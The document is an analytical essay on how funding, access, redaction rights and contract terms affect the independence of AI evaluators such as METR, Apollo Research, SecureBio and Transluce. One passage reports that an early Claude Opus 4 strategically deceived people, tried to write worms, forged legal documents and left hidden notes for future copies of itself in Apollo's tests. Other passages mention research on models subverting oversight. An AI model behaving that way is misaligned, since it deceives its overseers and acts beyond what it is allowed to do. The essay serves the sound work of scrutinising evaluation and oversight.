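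This is a form of opinion shopping in which a lab tries many models with one evaluator, instead of taking one model to many evaluators. The advantage came from access rather than fees. LMArena later began selling evaluations to labs and other companies, in September 2025, and raised money at a valuation of $1.7 billion in January 2026. Some of the companies it ranks are therefore potential or actual customers. No public evidence shows that buying its services improves a model's rank, but nobody outside the company could easily check.

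### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

Evaluators that take a lab's money sometimes still report serious problems with its models. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version and found that it deceived people strategically more often than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. In some tests the model tried to write computer worms, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, but advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card.

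Apollo was probably paid for this work. Anthropic wrote that it had "contracted with" Apollo, and Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), published six months later, states that Apollo generally asks for a fair market price and refuses contingent payments. Neither document gives an amount, and Apollo may not have had the same norms in May. If Apollo was paid, this is the clearest known example of an evaluator giving a client very unwelcome advice and the client publishing it.

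Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests. It attributed most of it to the early version's readiness to obey harmful instructions, a problem it said it had since fixed. It also noted that in many of its tests, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost" and used obviously invented company names. Anthropic still called the increase in deception over an earlier Claude model highly concerning.

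The lab didn't have results from the outside evaluator's tests on the final model, so it relied on its own tests of similar scenarios to conclude that the released version behaved roughly like other models on the market. The public therefore got an outside opinion only on an early version it couldn't use, and had to rely mainly on the lab's opinion of the released model. Bad news about an early version also does a lab relatively little harm, because the lab can report the fault and the repair together. A recommendation against releasing the finished model would have been a much harder test of both companies.

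Criticising Anthropic doesn't seem to have ruined Apollo Research's business. In January 2026, Apollo announced it was becoming a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated social mission), citing rapidly growing demand for its evaluations, and OpenAI later brought it in as an embedded evaluator. This one case doesn't establish how labs usually treat critics, especially since OpenAI competes with Anthropic, the client Apollo had criticised.

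### METR's November 2026 reports on Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is evidence about dependence on access more than dependence on revenue. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how quickly Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the improvement came from AI. They conducted about 15 interviews and examined internal data that no outsider had seen.

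Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores, the main analysis gave an acceleration of 1.9 times, and other reasonable methods gave 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up.

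Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In August, Anthropic put the speed-up below a factor of two in its public risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private version implied a figure of 1.97.

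METR published its conclusions in two reports on 5 November. In one, a review of the risk report, it accepted that the risk was low but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR also judged that the public version of the risk report understated the acceleration overall. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project and saw only the redacted version, went further and concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration by the time the reports came out.

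These findings contradicted Anthropic on a point that mattered to it while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, which probably did reflect independence to a large extent. But even these findings weren't simply adverse. The finding on the threshold was awkward for Anthropic's safety record, while the finding that its models were improving twice as fast as before could have helped its share price, because investors may welcome faster progress.

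Anthropic told METR that it had redacted most of the key evidence to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. His reason is credible, since rivals would like to know how Anthropic trains its models. But outsiders cannot tell from the redactions whether the material was commercially sensitive or merely embarrassing.

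Readers therefore have to trust METR, and METR said this was more than ideal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the published numbers as only the part of the argument METR could make in public, and thought the unpublished part was stronger. He may be right, but readers can't judge how strong that part is without seeing the evidence.

METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during the project, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR warned that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR hadn't reached a conclusion, so the public learned about the check but not what METR would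 have concluded.

In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR far more access than before. In terms of the earlier model, a bad report didn't lower the chance of being invited back in this one case. But Anthropic may have wanted METR because of its reputation for criticism, in which case a less famous evaluator couldn't count on the same treatment.

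### The reports nobody sees

More cases like these wouldn't settle the question, because whether a report is published depends partly on what it found. Suppose evaluators write 20 reports for labs, ten favourable and ten adverse, and nine of the favourable reports are published but only five of the adverse ones. Even if every published report were honest, a reader would see 14 reports and conclude that 36% of evaluations end badly for the lab, when the true figure is 50%.

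Labs have had the power to block publication of evaluators' reports. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review of its misalignment risks, but Jurkovic and colleagues recorded at the top of the review that it didn't, and that it made no redactions. That is a point in Anthropic's favour, but nobody can calculate from published reports alone how often labs use a veto, because the vetoed reports are missing.

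Because the fees AI evaluators receive are rarely public, a researcher could find that some evaluators are more lenient than others and still be unable to test whether the lenient ones depend more on the lab. It can even be unclear whether an evaluator was paid at all, as in Apollo's case. The study of Indian rating agencies could compare clients that paid more with clients that paid less because regulators had made the agencies publish those payments.

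*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews research showing that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe models without an invitation risk losing access or receiving legal threats. If labs avoid strict evaluators, those evaluators never write the reports that would show how strict they are. Comparing paid with unpaid evaluators wouldn't reveal whether labs do this, because labs have usually given both groups access.

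### How a direct test could work

An experiment could avoid most of these gaps by giving the same model to two teams and randomly deciding who pays each team. It would need models with known faults, so the organisers could tell whether a report was right. Researchers can already build such models. In 2025, a group at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it, and three succeeded.

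The experiment could run like this:

1. The organisers plant several faults in each model and keep the list secret from both the lab's staff who deal with evaluators and the teams.
2. For each model they draw two qualified teams and toss a coin. The lab pays one, and a foundation or government pays the other.
3. Both teams get the same fee, time, access, tokens and questions. The lab may offer its own team more paid work afterwards, but has no influence over the other team's next job.
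4. Each team deposits its raw notes with the organisers before it writes its report.
5. Judges who don't know who paid compare the reports with the notes and with the list of faults.

The third step matters because a one-off fee creates little dependence. If the team the lab pays has no hope of another contract, the experiment tests only the effect of who pays and leaves out the main reason to please the lab.

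The notes help to separate two effects. If the lab-paid teams find as many faults as the others but report fewer of them, or describe them more mildly, they are softening their findings. If they find fewer faults, they may be looking less hard. Random assignment can't detect opinion shopping because it removes the lab's choice of evaluator. Letting labs choose from the same teams in a second round could show whether they favour those that reported fewer faults in the first.

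The number of teams needn't be enormous. Suppose teams plainly report 70% of the planted faults on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference at the 5% significance level, the organisers would need about 29 unrelated teams in each group, or 58 in all, each testing an unrelated model. Comparing two teams on the same model removes some of the variation, because hard faults are hard for both. If the two teams' scores have a correlation of 0.5, about 16 pairs (32 assignments) would be enough. Detecting a 5-point difference would still require more than 120 pairs.

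If each assignment took as much staff time as METR's recent work at Anthropic, 32 assignments would take about 17 person-years, which is a lot for a field with perhaps a few hundred specialists. If two people spent two weeks on each, the total would be only about two and a half person-years. A short test would work reasonably well with planted faults, but would be less informative about broad judgements such as whether catastrophic risk is low.

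The participants would know they were in an experiment, so the lab-paid teams would probably be more careful than usual and the lab more tolerant. Both kinds of team would also rely on the lab for access, unless the organisers used an open-weight model. For both reasons, the measured difference would probably understate the effect of dependence in ordinary work. A clear difference would therefore be strong evidence against having labs pay their evaluators, but a small one would be less conclusive.

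## Contract and disclosure rules when the lab controls the work

Labs and evaluators can't wait for such an experiment before signing contracts, and they signed several in the autumn of 2026. Even when the lab chooses the evaluator, the right terms can make an adverse report less costly for the evaluator or make it easier to notice when a report has been softened.

### Fees and the length of the contract

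A fixed fee with no contingent payment is the usual starting point. The ban on contingent payment should also cover non-cash rewards, such as shares or free compute. Even under these terms, the evaluator can hope for another contract from the lab.

A fixed fee may also discourage an evaluator from investigating unexpected results. Suppose the fee is $500,000 and testing costs $20,000 a day, so the fee covers 25 days of testing. If a suspicious result on day 25 needs ten more days of work, the evaluator loses $200,000 by investigating it.

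Assessments sometimes take longer than planned. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how METR and Redwood Research, both nonprofits, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident but spent six. OpenAI agreed to the extra visits, but an evaluator shouldn't have to rely on the lab's agreement. The contract could set aside extra money and access that the evaluator can use without asking.

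Payment in advance stops a lab from withholding the last instalment after an adverse report, but the risk of losing that instalment is usually small compared with the loss of future work. If half of a $1 million fee is due on delivery, and an adverse report makes the lab 20 percentage points more likely to refuse to pay, the evaluator's expected loss is $100,000. In the earlier example, the threat to future business was worth $1.2 million. Prepayment still matters to a small nonprofit with little cash, but the lab then risks paying for poor work. An escrow agent could hold the fee and release it once the evaluator delivers a report that covers the agreed scope, whatever its conclusions.

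Multi-year contracts do more, because most reports then come well before the lab decides on renewal. Suppose an evaluator writes one report a year under a four-year contract, and the effect of an adverse report on the chance of renewal halves with each year that passes. With future business worth $3 million, as before, an adverse report would have these expected costs:

| Year of the report | Fall in the chance of renewal | Expected cost |
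|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 points | $150,000 |
| 2 | 10 points | $300,000 |
| 3 | 20 points | $600,000 |
| 4 | 40 points | $1.2 million |

Under annual contracts, each of these reports would cost the evaluator $1.2 million. If softening a report still has an expected cost of $500,000, the evaluator has a financial reason to soften only in the last two years of the longer contract. But a longer contract is also worth more to the evaluator. If renewal is worth $6 million, the cost of each report doubles, and the evaluator has a financial reason to soften every report except the first year's. A non-renewable contract would remove the pressure at the end, but the evaluator would have to leave when it knew the lab's systems best.

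A four-year contract offers an evaluator little protection if the lab can cancel it with a month's notice. The contract could allow the lab to end it early only for a breach, have an arbitrator decide whether one occurred, and otherwise require the lab to pay the remaining fees. The parties could also agree to make dismissals public. American listed companies that change auditors must announce the change within four business days and report recent disagreements, and the departing auditor states in a letter whether it agrees with the company's account. Under a similar rule, a lab could still dismiss an evaluator over its findings, but doing so would be embarrassing.

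None of these terms requires a lab to commission an assessment. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the labs' industry body, said its members use outside assessments "where appropriate". Charnock and colleagues note that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain similar qualifications. Labs may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect good results. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to retain an independent auditor every year, but it seems to let them choose the auditor.

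### Who controls the report

Editorial control means that the evaluator decides what the report concludes and how to word it. The lab can't rewrite a finding, but it may still be able to delete the evidence for it. Editorial control is therefore of little use if the lab has a broad redaction right.

Amodei proposed letting a lab redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" is the weak point, because unfavourable findings about a lab's safeguards are often commercially sensitive too. The contract could narrow the phrase to trade secrets and let someone outside the lab settle disputes about what counts as one.

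Redaction rights have often been broader than Amodei's proposal. In the Hugging Face investigation, according to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms. Anthropic could also redact anything non-public from the assessment that METR published on 5 November. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Knowing where the gaps were let readers lower their confidence in particular findings. METR's earlier report on four labs didn't need the labs' approval, but it left out some supporting context without marking each omission.

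Labs also need time to read a report before it comes out. The principles OpenAI published for outside assessors in September include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is reasonable for a security hole attackers could exploit. But if the lab can keep extending it, the lab effectively has a veto, and the report may describe a model that has already been replaced. A firm deadline limits this power. If the lab hasn't fixed the flaw by then, the evaluator could withhold the technical details and publish the rest.

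A contract might include an exit clause, which lets the lab block publication of the findings but requires disclosure that the assessment took place. Charnock and colleagues recommend that labs shouldn't be able to block publication, but they think such a clause could persuade reluctant labs to take part. In the earlier example of 20 reports, labs suppressed one of ten favourable reports and five of ten adverse ones. If the labs had to disclose all 20 assessments, readers would learn of six that they otherwise wouldn't know about. They would have good reason to suspect that the missing findings were adverse, as five of the six were.

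### Retaliation and other business

A lab that dislikes a report could sue the evaluator, so a contract can include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action over good-faith work within the agreed scope. It can also preserve the evaluator's whistleblowing rights. These terms reduce the fear of lawsuits, but the lab's staff could still retaliate by answering questions slowly or refusing requests for more access, and the evaluator would struggle to prove that this was retaliation.

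Publishing a record of requests makes this kind of obstruction easier to see, though it can't show why a lab didn't invite an evaluator back. For its work at OpenAI, Transluce plans to report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

If an evaluator is banned from doing other business with the lab, it doesn't have to fear losing consulting work or software sales over a harsh report. The ban is easier to enforce if it lists the forbidden services, as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does for auditors, than if it only covers "significant" business. Under a strict version, Accenture couldn't evaluate Anthropic because it sells services built on Claude. This would remove a conflict of interest but exclude one of the few large firms willing to do the work. A ban also doesn't reduce the evaluator's dependence on evaluation fees, and may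 increase it by closing off other income.

### Cooling-off periods and rotation

A contract may protect the evaluator but still leave its staff with reasons to please the lab, because a researcher's best-paid job option is often at a lab, possibly the one under review. A cooling-off period makes researchers wait before taking such a job. Senior American bank examiners must wait a year before joining a bank they supervised, and an accounting firm can't audit a company whose chief executive worked on the company's audit for that firm within the past year.

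A one-year wait before evaluators can join a lab they assessed may be too short in AI. If a researcher earns $200,000 and a lab would pay four times as much, moving is worth an extra $2.4 million over four years. Waiting a year reduces this to $1.8 million, which is still a strong incentive. The wait probably helps more by separating the report from the job offer, since the lab may not need the same person a year later. A longer wait would weaken the incentive further but make evaluators harder to recruit. The lab could instead promise not to hire them for a set period, which would at least put the duty on the richer party. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the restriction could also cover the lab's competitors.

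Rotating the evaluation team addresses the risk that people who work alongside a lab's staff for months will start to share their assumptions. A new team also has no earlier judgements to defend. But it has to learn the lab's systems from scratch, and the evaluator needs enough staff to replace the old team. Apollo Research had 15 to 20 staff by a January estimate. If it is still that size, the six people it is sending to OpenAI make up 30% to 40% of the organisation, so it could hardly rotate them. An easier substitute is to have colleagues who don't work inside the lab review the findings.

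Rotation is also a weak remedy on its own. Gujarat's old rules required audit firms to give up a factory after three years, but factories could choose the next firm, and the auditors' reports were still badly wrong.

### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1 turns some of these terms into a common standard, with a checklist that an evaluator completes for each evaluation. Much of the standard concerns the quality of the work. For example, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* says that evaluators need at least open-ended query access to the model, and enough compute and time to explore it. They also need autonomy over scope, methods and the presentation of results. These conditions are also relevant to funding, because a lab that controls the compute can limit what an evaluator finds even if it pays the evaluator nothing.

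Clause 2.2, as Bak-Coleman quotes it, sets the condition that the lab "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". A lab that owned the evaluator would plainly violate this. It is less clear whether a lab would violate it by supplying 60% of the evaluator's income without having shares, a board seat or the right to give orders. The evaluator would depend heavily on the lab but could argue that the lab doesn't control it.

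Clause 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. Item 3 covers ownership stakes, including a competitor's stake in the evaluator. Item 5 covers evaluation staff who also work for the lab or its direct competitors. Disclosing one of these ties doesn't disqualify the evaluator, and the clause doesn't require the evaluator to end the tie.

SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, has published an account of how it applies the standard. It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, while for other assessments it accepts no funding, and every public report discloses which applies. It never accepts funding that depends on its results. Because it charges only costs, SecureBio has no profit at stake, but it still has something to lose if those costs include the salaries of people it would otherwise have to lay off.

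SecureBio shows its reports to labs before publication so they can identify confidential business information. Labs have no authority to remove results for being unfavourable, and SecureBio indicates whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. SecureBio also withholds information that could help someone build a biological weapon, for reasons unrelated to the lab's interests. Unless SecureBio labels these omissions, an outsider can't easily distinguish them from those that protect business information.

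Some of SecureBio's rules go beyond AEF-1. It keeps some test questions entirely to itself and compares models' scores on those with their scores on the rest. It doesn't give labs the solutions to its private tests, and it reports only summary scores, so that labs can't improve a model on specific questions. Withholding the solutions would have prevented one of the main problems with FrontierMath, which was that OpenAI had most of them. Where disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio also publishes its own report or statement alongside the lab's, which makes it harder for the lab to quote only the reassuring parts in its system card.

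SecureBio assesses its own compliance with a standard it helped create. The standard's rules are clear enough for an outsider to notice some violations, such as a public report with no funding statement, but checking whether a lab influenced a report's wording would require the drafts and the contract.

### The open letter of 18 September

Embedded evaluators are more exposed to the lab than those who test a model remotely, and the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) contains stricter demands for them. More than 100 people signed this open letter, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Leaders or staff of Transluce, METR and SecureBio also signed, and their organisations could gain work from it. The letter sets out five conditions:

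1. Evaluators are meaningfully independent and keep full editorial control. Frontier AI companies don't own or govern them, do no other significant business with them and offer no reward that depends on the findings.
2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and evaluators can report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak directly to the company's board, and redactions are time-limited and restricted to intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
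4. The company can't retaliate over unflattering findings or reasonable methods, and funding mechanisms give evaluators confidence that their money will continue.
5. Evaluators get access equivalent to that of the senior employees who carry out similar risk assessments.

The fourth condition comes closest to addressing revenue dependence. A ban on contingent payment protects only the fee for the current report, while this condition also protects the evaluator's income after a report the lab dislikes. However, the letter doesn't specify a mechanism, and the lab's promise would be hard to enforce once the contract had expired. An outside backer could instead guarantee the income by making up for the lost future business, which in the earlier example would cost an average of $1.2 million per adverse report. The evaluator would then lose no income by being candid, but the backer would need some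 way to tell whether the lab had dropped the evaluator for its candour or for poor work.

The second condition protects less against financial influence than it may seem to. Several evaluators can check one another, but a lab that chooses them all can still choose lenient ones. Publishing their disagreements helps because readers can then compare a lenient report with a stricter one.

### The 2026 agreements compared

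The labs' agreements meet some of these conditions. A term marked "unclear" in the table may be in the contract but not in the announcement, so readers should ask for it before relying on the evaluator's report.

| Lab and evaluator | Payment and in-kind support | Access | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | No payment; equipment, workspace and, for the November assessment, free tokens | Six staff with employee-like access | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto but can require some redactions |
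| Anthropic and Accenture | Anthropic pays; amount undisclosed | Less than METR | More limited right to publish; redaction terms unclear |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | Unclear; SecureBio takes cost funding for some assessments | Less than METR | More limited right to publish than METR; SecureBio's policy rejects redactions that hide bad results |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Unclear; Apollo generally charges a market price | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | Apollo reports publicly and can explain its limits; OpenAI can redact |
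| OpenAI and METR | METR takes no lab funding; in-kind support unclear | Within an agreed scope | METR publishes; OpenAI can redact and request delays |
| OpenAI and Transluce | No payment; compute, devices and workspace | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected evaluations | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Unclear | Within an agreed scope | Goodfire publishes; OpenAI can redact and request delays |

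Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest to the letter. Anthropic gave up a veto over METR's risk assessments, though it had held one over a separate METR review in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) also quotes Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face, who said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

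METR's access doesn't extend to Anthropic's other evaluators. Accenture is the least protected, because its other business with Anthropic also fails the letter's first condition. The Forum published the letter the same day Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership.

OpenAI embedded more organisations at once, but on narrower terms. In September, Apollo Research called for access equivalent to an employee's, but in November it accepted less. Although Apollo can't look wherever it likes, it will study a wide range of questions during its four months at OpenAI: whether training encourages models to subvert oversight, whether evaluations can detect this, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

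Apollo Research says that its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency", is an essential part of the agreement. This right is valuable because it lets the public learn about access problems, but it doesn't replace access. If OpenAI refuses to show Apollo a training run, Apollo may be able to tell readers about the refusal, but not whether the model misbehaved.

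Transluce has published the most detailed terms, and says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff may take part and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible, but the approval also lets OpenAI keep out someone it considers difficult. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about any such model. This is a serious gap, because models under internal testing were responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Readers won't see the complete findings, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will, so they will reach somebody other than OpenAI's managers.

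Transluce and OpenAI also plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. The six-week pilot starts in early December and should end around mid-January, so Transluce may be writing its report while OpenAI is deciding how much access to give it next. Transluce deserves credit for disclosing the plan, since readers would otherwise have no reason to suspect it.

Despite these limits, Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily, and he hoped they would lead to the employee-level access Altman had promised. That seems a fair judgement of a first agreement, but it would be harder to defend if OpenAI offered the same terms again.

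### Bak-Coleman's criticisms of AEF-1

In December 2026, Bak-Coleman argued that AEF-1 makes evaluations captured by industry look independent. He illustrated this with a satirical story in which the Raggedy Andy doll assesses his sister's AI company while she offers him a job at four times his salary. Andy writes a favourable report and takes the job, and no specific question in AEF-1's checklist would catch the conflict.

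Bak-Coleman's first real example is METR's assessment of Anthropic, during which one evaluator discussed a job with Anthropic. The checklist question covers staff who "simultaneously work for" the lab or its direct competitors, so METR correctly answered "No". Bak-Coleman is right that the question is too narrow. It also leaves out people who have just left a lab, while the journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. He points to a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a report that covered OpenAI, but that report's checklist didn't list the earlier job. Another researcher had consulted for OpenAI and later coauthored a Transluce evaluation of GPT-4o, whose system card lists him as a contributor.

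AEF-1's general clause requires disclosure of potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, which plainly includes a job offer from the lab under review. METR volunteered information about the job talks, which the specific question didn't cover. Because people are poor judges of their own conflicts, it would be safer to ask directly about past jobs, consulting, current talks and offers, which would add a few lines to a 19-page document.

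Bak-Coleman also objects that clause 2.2 rules out control by the lab under assessment but not by its competitors. He is right about the wording. OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic without violating the clause, although the evaluator would have to disclose any shares OpenAI held in it. Banning control by a competitor would probably exclude very few evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum could reasonably argue against a broader ban on all income from competitors, because evaluators in such a small field inevitably work with several competing labs. The Forum's own open letter has better wording, since it rules out ownership or governance by frontier AI companies in general. A minority stake, such as the one Anthropic bought in Goodfire, could still fall outside both rules.

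The hardest criticism to answer is that AEF-1 can't address an evaluator's desire for future access. Its conditions apply to a particular evaluation, but the pressure comes from wanting to do the next one. An evaluator could have ample access, full editorial control and no payment, answer every question truthfully, and still soften a finding so that the lab will invite it back. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* identifies the same limit in a different way. AEF-1 presupposes an evaluator that already has enough access for someone to assess, and doesn't cover whether it could obtain or keep that access on its own terms. The paper defines independence to include being able to continue from one model release to the next and to test a system adversarially without putting access at risk.

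AEF-1 is a minimum standard for evaluations, and it would be unfair to reject it for failing to change who owns the models, which no checklist can do. Adding a question about pending negotiations would at least let readers see when the pressure on evaluators is greatest, as Transluce's announcement does. Reducing that pressure would require guaranteed access to the models for several years, or a right of access that doesn't come from the lab.

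Bak-Coleman also considers the standard too lenient about ties through family, friends and colleagues, and about donors with undisclosed stakes in AI companies. His objections show that AEF-1 misses conflicts that medical journals and guideline panels routinely ask about. They don't establish his broader claim that the evaluations are captured, because a tie to a lab is a reason to suspect a report but doesn't prove that anyone changed it.

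### What disclosure can achieve

AEF-1 relies heavily on disclosure, so its value depends on what readers can do with the information. Suppose 30% of models have a serious fault. A candid evaluator reports the fault in 80% of the faulty models, a lenient one reports it in only 50%, and neither raises false alarms. A clean report from the candid evaluator leaves an 8% chance that the model has a serious fault, while one from the lenient evaluator leaves an 18% chance.

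If a report discloses that the lab paid for it, readers know that the evaluator may be lenient but not whether it is. They can't tell whether the risk is closer to 8% or 18%, a difference that could decide whether an agency buys the model. They may not know the direction of the bias either, since labs sometimes welcome alarming findings about what their models can do. Readers of medical trials are slightly better off because researchers have estimated how much sponsorship shifts results on average, though nobody can confidently apply that average to a single trial.

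Disclosure is more useful when an evaluator reports bad news about a lab that pays it. In the example, a reported fault is real whichever evaluator reports it. In practice, a reader who knows about the payment has more reason to believe the criticism, because the evaluator risked losing the lab's business by publishing it.

A disclosure rule can also hurt candid evaluators. If readers discount every paid report by the same amount, an evaluator that resists pressure gets no more credit than one that gives in, so it has less reason to protect its reputation. A candid evaluator could avoid this by publishing evidence such as its original test plan, the changes the lab requested and its record of adverse findings. Readers learn more about the evaluator's conduct from this evidence than from a statement that it may have a conflict of interest.

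The disclosure should also state amounts and cover free compute and contracts under negotiation. Buyers could then reject evaluators whose dependence on a lab exceeds a chosen limit, and researchers could test whether evaluators that depend more on a lab write milder reports about it, as others have done for Indian rating agencies.

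## Funding evaluators by donation

An evaluator can also avoid depending on a lab's fees by charging nothing and raising donations instead. METR, which assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, relies on donors to pay its staff, so its finances are a good test of how much independence donations can give an evaluator.

### METR's rules

METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations that frontier lab employees make or direct. It was once open to gifts from lab employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as these made up less than half of its funding. That ceiling was more than three times the looser of the two accounting benchmarks, although the money would have come from many individuals rather than one client.

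As currently worded, the ban depends only on where donors work, so it doesn't stop donations from a lab's investors or from former employees who kept their shares.

METR accepts free model access and tokens from labs. It uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, and several labs have given it access when it wasn't evaluating their models. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that tokens are the main product labs sell, and that an organisation which takes millions of dollars' worth of them isn't financially independent.

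Nobody has published the value of the tokens that labs give METR. METR had revenue of $13.6 million in 2024, according to *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, ProPublica's summary of its tax return. If one lab had also given it tokens worth about $1.5 million, that lab would have supplied 10% of METR's total support, or 15% if the tokens were worth $2.4 million. List prices probably overstate the benefit, since METR might have bought far fewer tokens if it had to pay for them. METR could easily publish the figure for each lab, which would settle the argument.

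METR also has a conflict-of-interest policy, and *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes it. Under the policy, METR must record every potential conflict of the staff working on a risk assessment and what those staff contributed. It must then consider whether a reasonable person outside the organisation would trust the assessment materially less after reading the full record. METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports.

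This "reasonable person" test is broader than a checklist because it covers conflicts that nobody thought to list, such as discussing a job with the lab under review. But METR's own staff have to imagine what the reasonable person would think, and people tend to underestimate their own bias. Another limitation is that the quoted test is about staff, not donors.

### Where METR's money comes from

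Contributions made up 99.7% of METR's revenue in 2024, and the rest was investment income. METR reported no income from selling services on its tax return, which supports its statement that labs don't pay it, at least in cash and for that year. Free tokens wouldn't appear on the return, because American charities don't count donated services as contributions there.

METR names many of its donors on its website. Its first large funding came through the Audacious Project, an initiative housed at the conference organiser TED. Other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Sijbrandij Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute. METR also gets money from pooled funds, such as those of Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI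 Office.

METR gives no amounts for any of these, but one figure is available from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises wealthy donors on grants. In its 2025 round, the fund recommended $204,000 for METR, about 1.5% of METR's revenue in the previous year. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* names the funder as Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

### What the model costs

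Beth Barnes, METR's founder, has said that hiring is the main constraint on METR's work and that fundraising is one of the constraints on hiring. METR needs people who understand how labs train their models and build safeguards, and these people could often work at a lab instead. METR's 2024 return lists nobody who received more than $275,000, even counting pay from related organisations. Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35. Giving each of them a $250,000 raise would cost $8.75 million a year, more than the $8.2 million METR spent in total in 2024.

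Refusing lab employees' money also excludes some of the richest people who care about AI safety. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, about $112 billion, and the company has matched employees' donations at up to three to one. Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the value of this giving depends on Anthropic's share price. METR has good reason to avoid this money, but few other donors could offer as much.

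Grants are also hard to predict. At the end of 2024, METR had net assets of $5.4 million, enough for about eight months at that year's rate of spending. The $204,000 recommendation would have covered nine days, and the fund warned that the funder might not make some recommended grants if they were too difficult or slow to finalise. By contrast, the $71 million in commitments that METR announced in August 2026 was more than five times its 2024 revenue. An organisation can't hire years in advance on the chance of such a windfall.

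METR's size limits what it can check. It has placed six people at Anthropic, and doing the same at four labs in total would take 24 of its roughly 35 staff. Gyges argues that so few people couldn't even record what a company with thousands of employees is doing, let alone restrain it. That is a fair objection to presenting METR as the equivalent of a bank regulator, but it matters less for an investigation of one question, such as how fast a lab's models are improving.

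Apollo Research favours fees partly because it wants AI evaluation to develop as larger, established industries have. Fees have the advantage that income rises with the number of evaluations. An evaluator funded by donations has to persuade its donors to give more whenever labs ask for more work.

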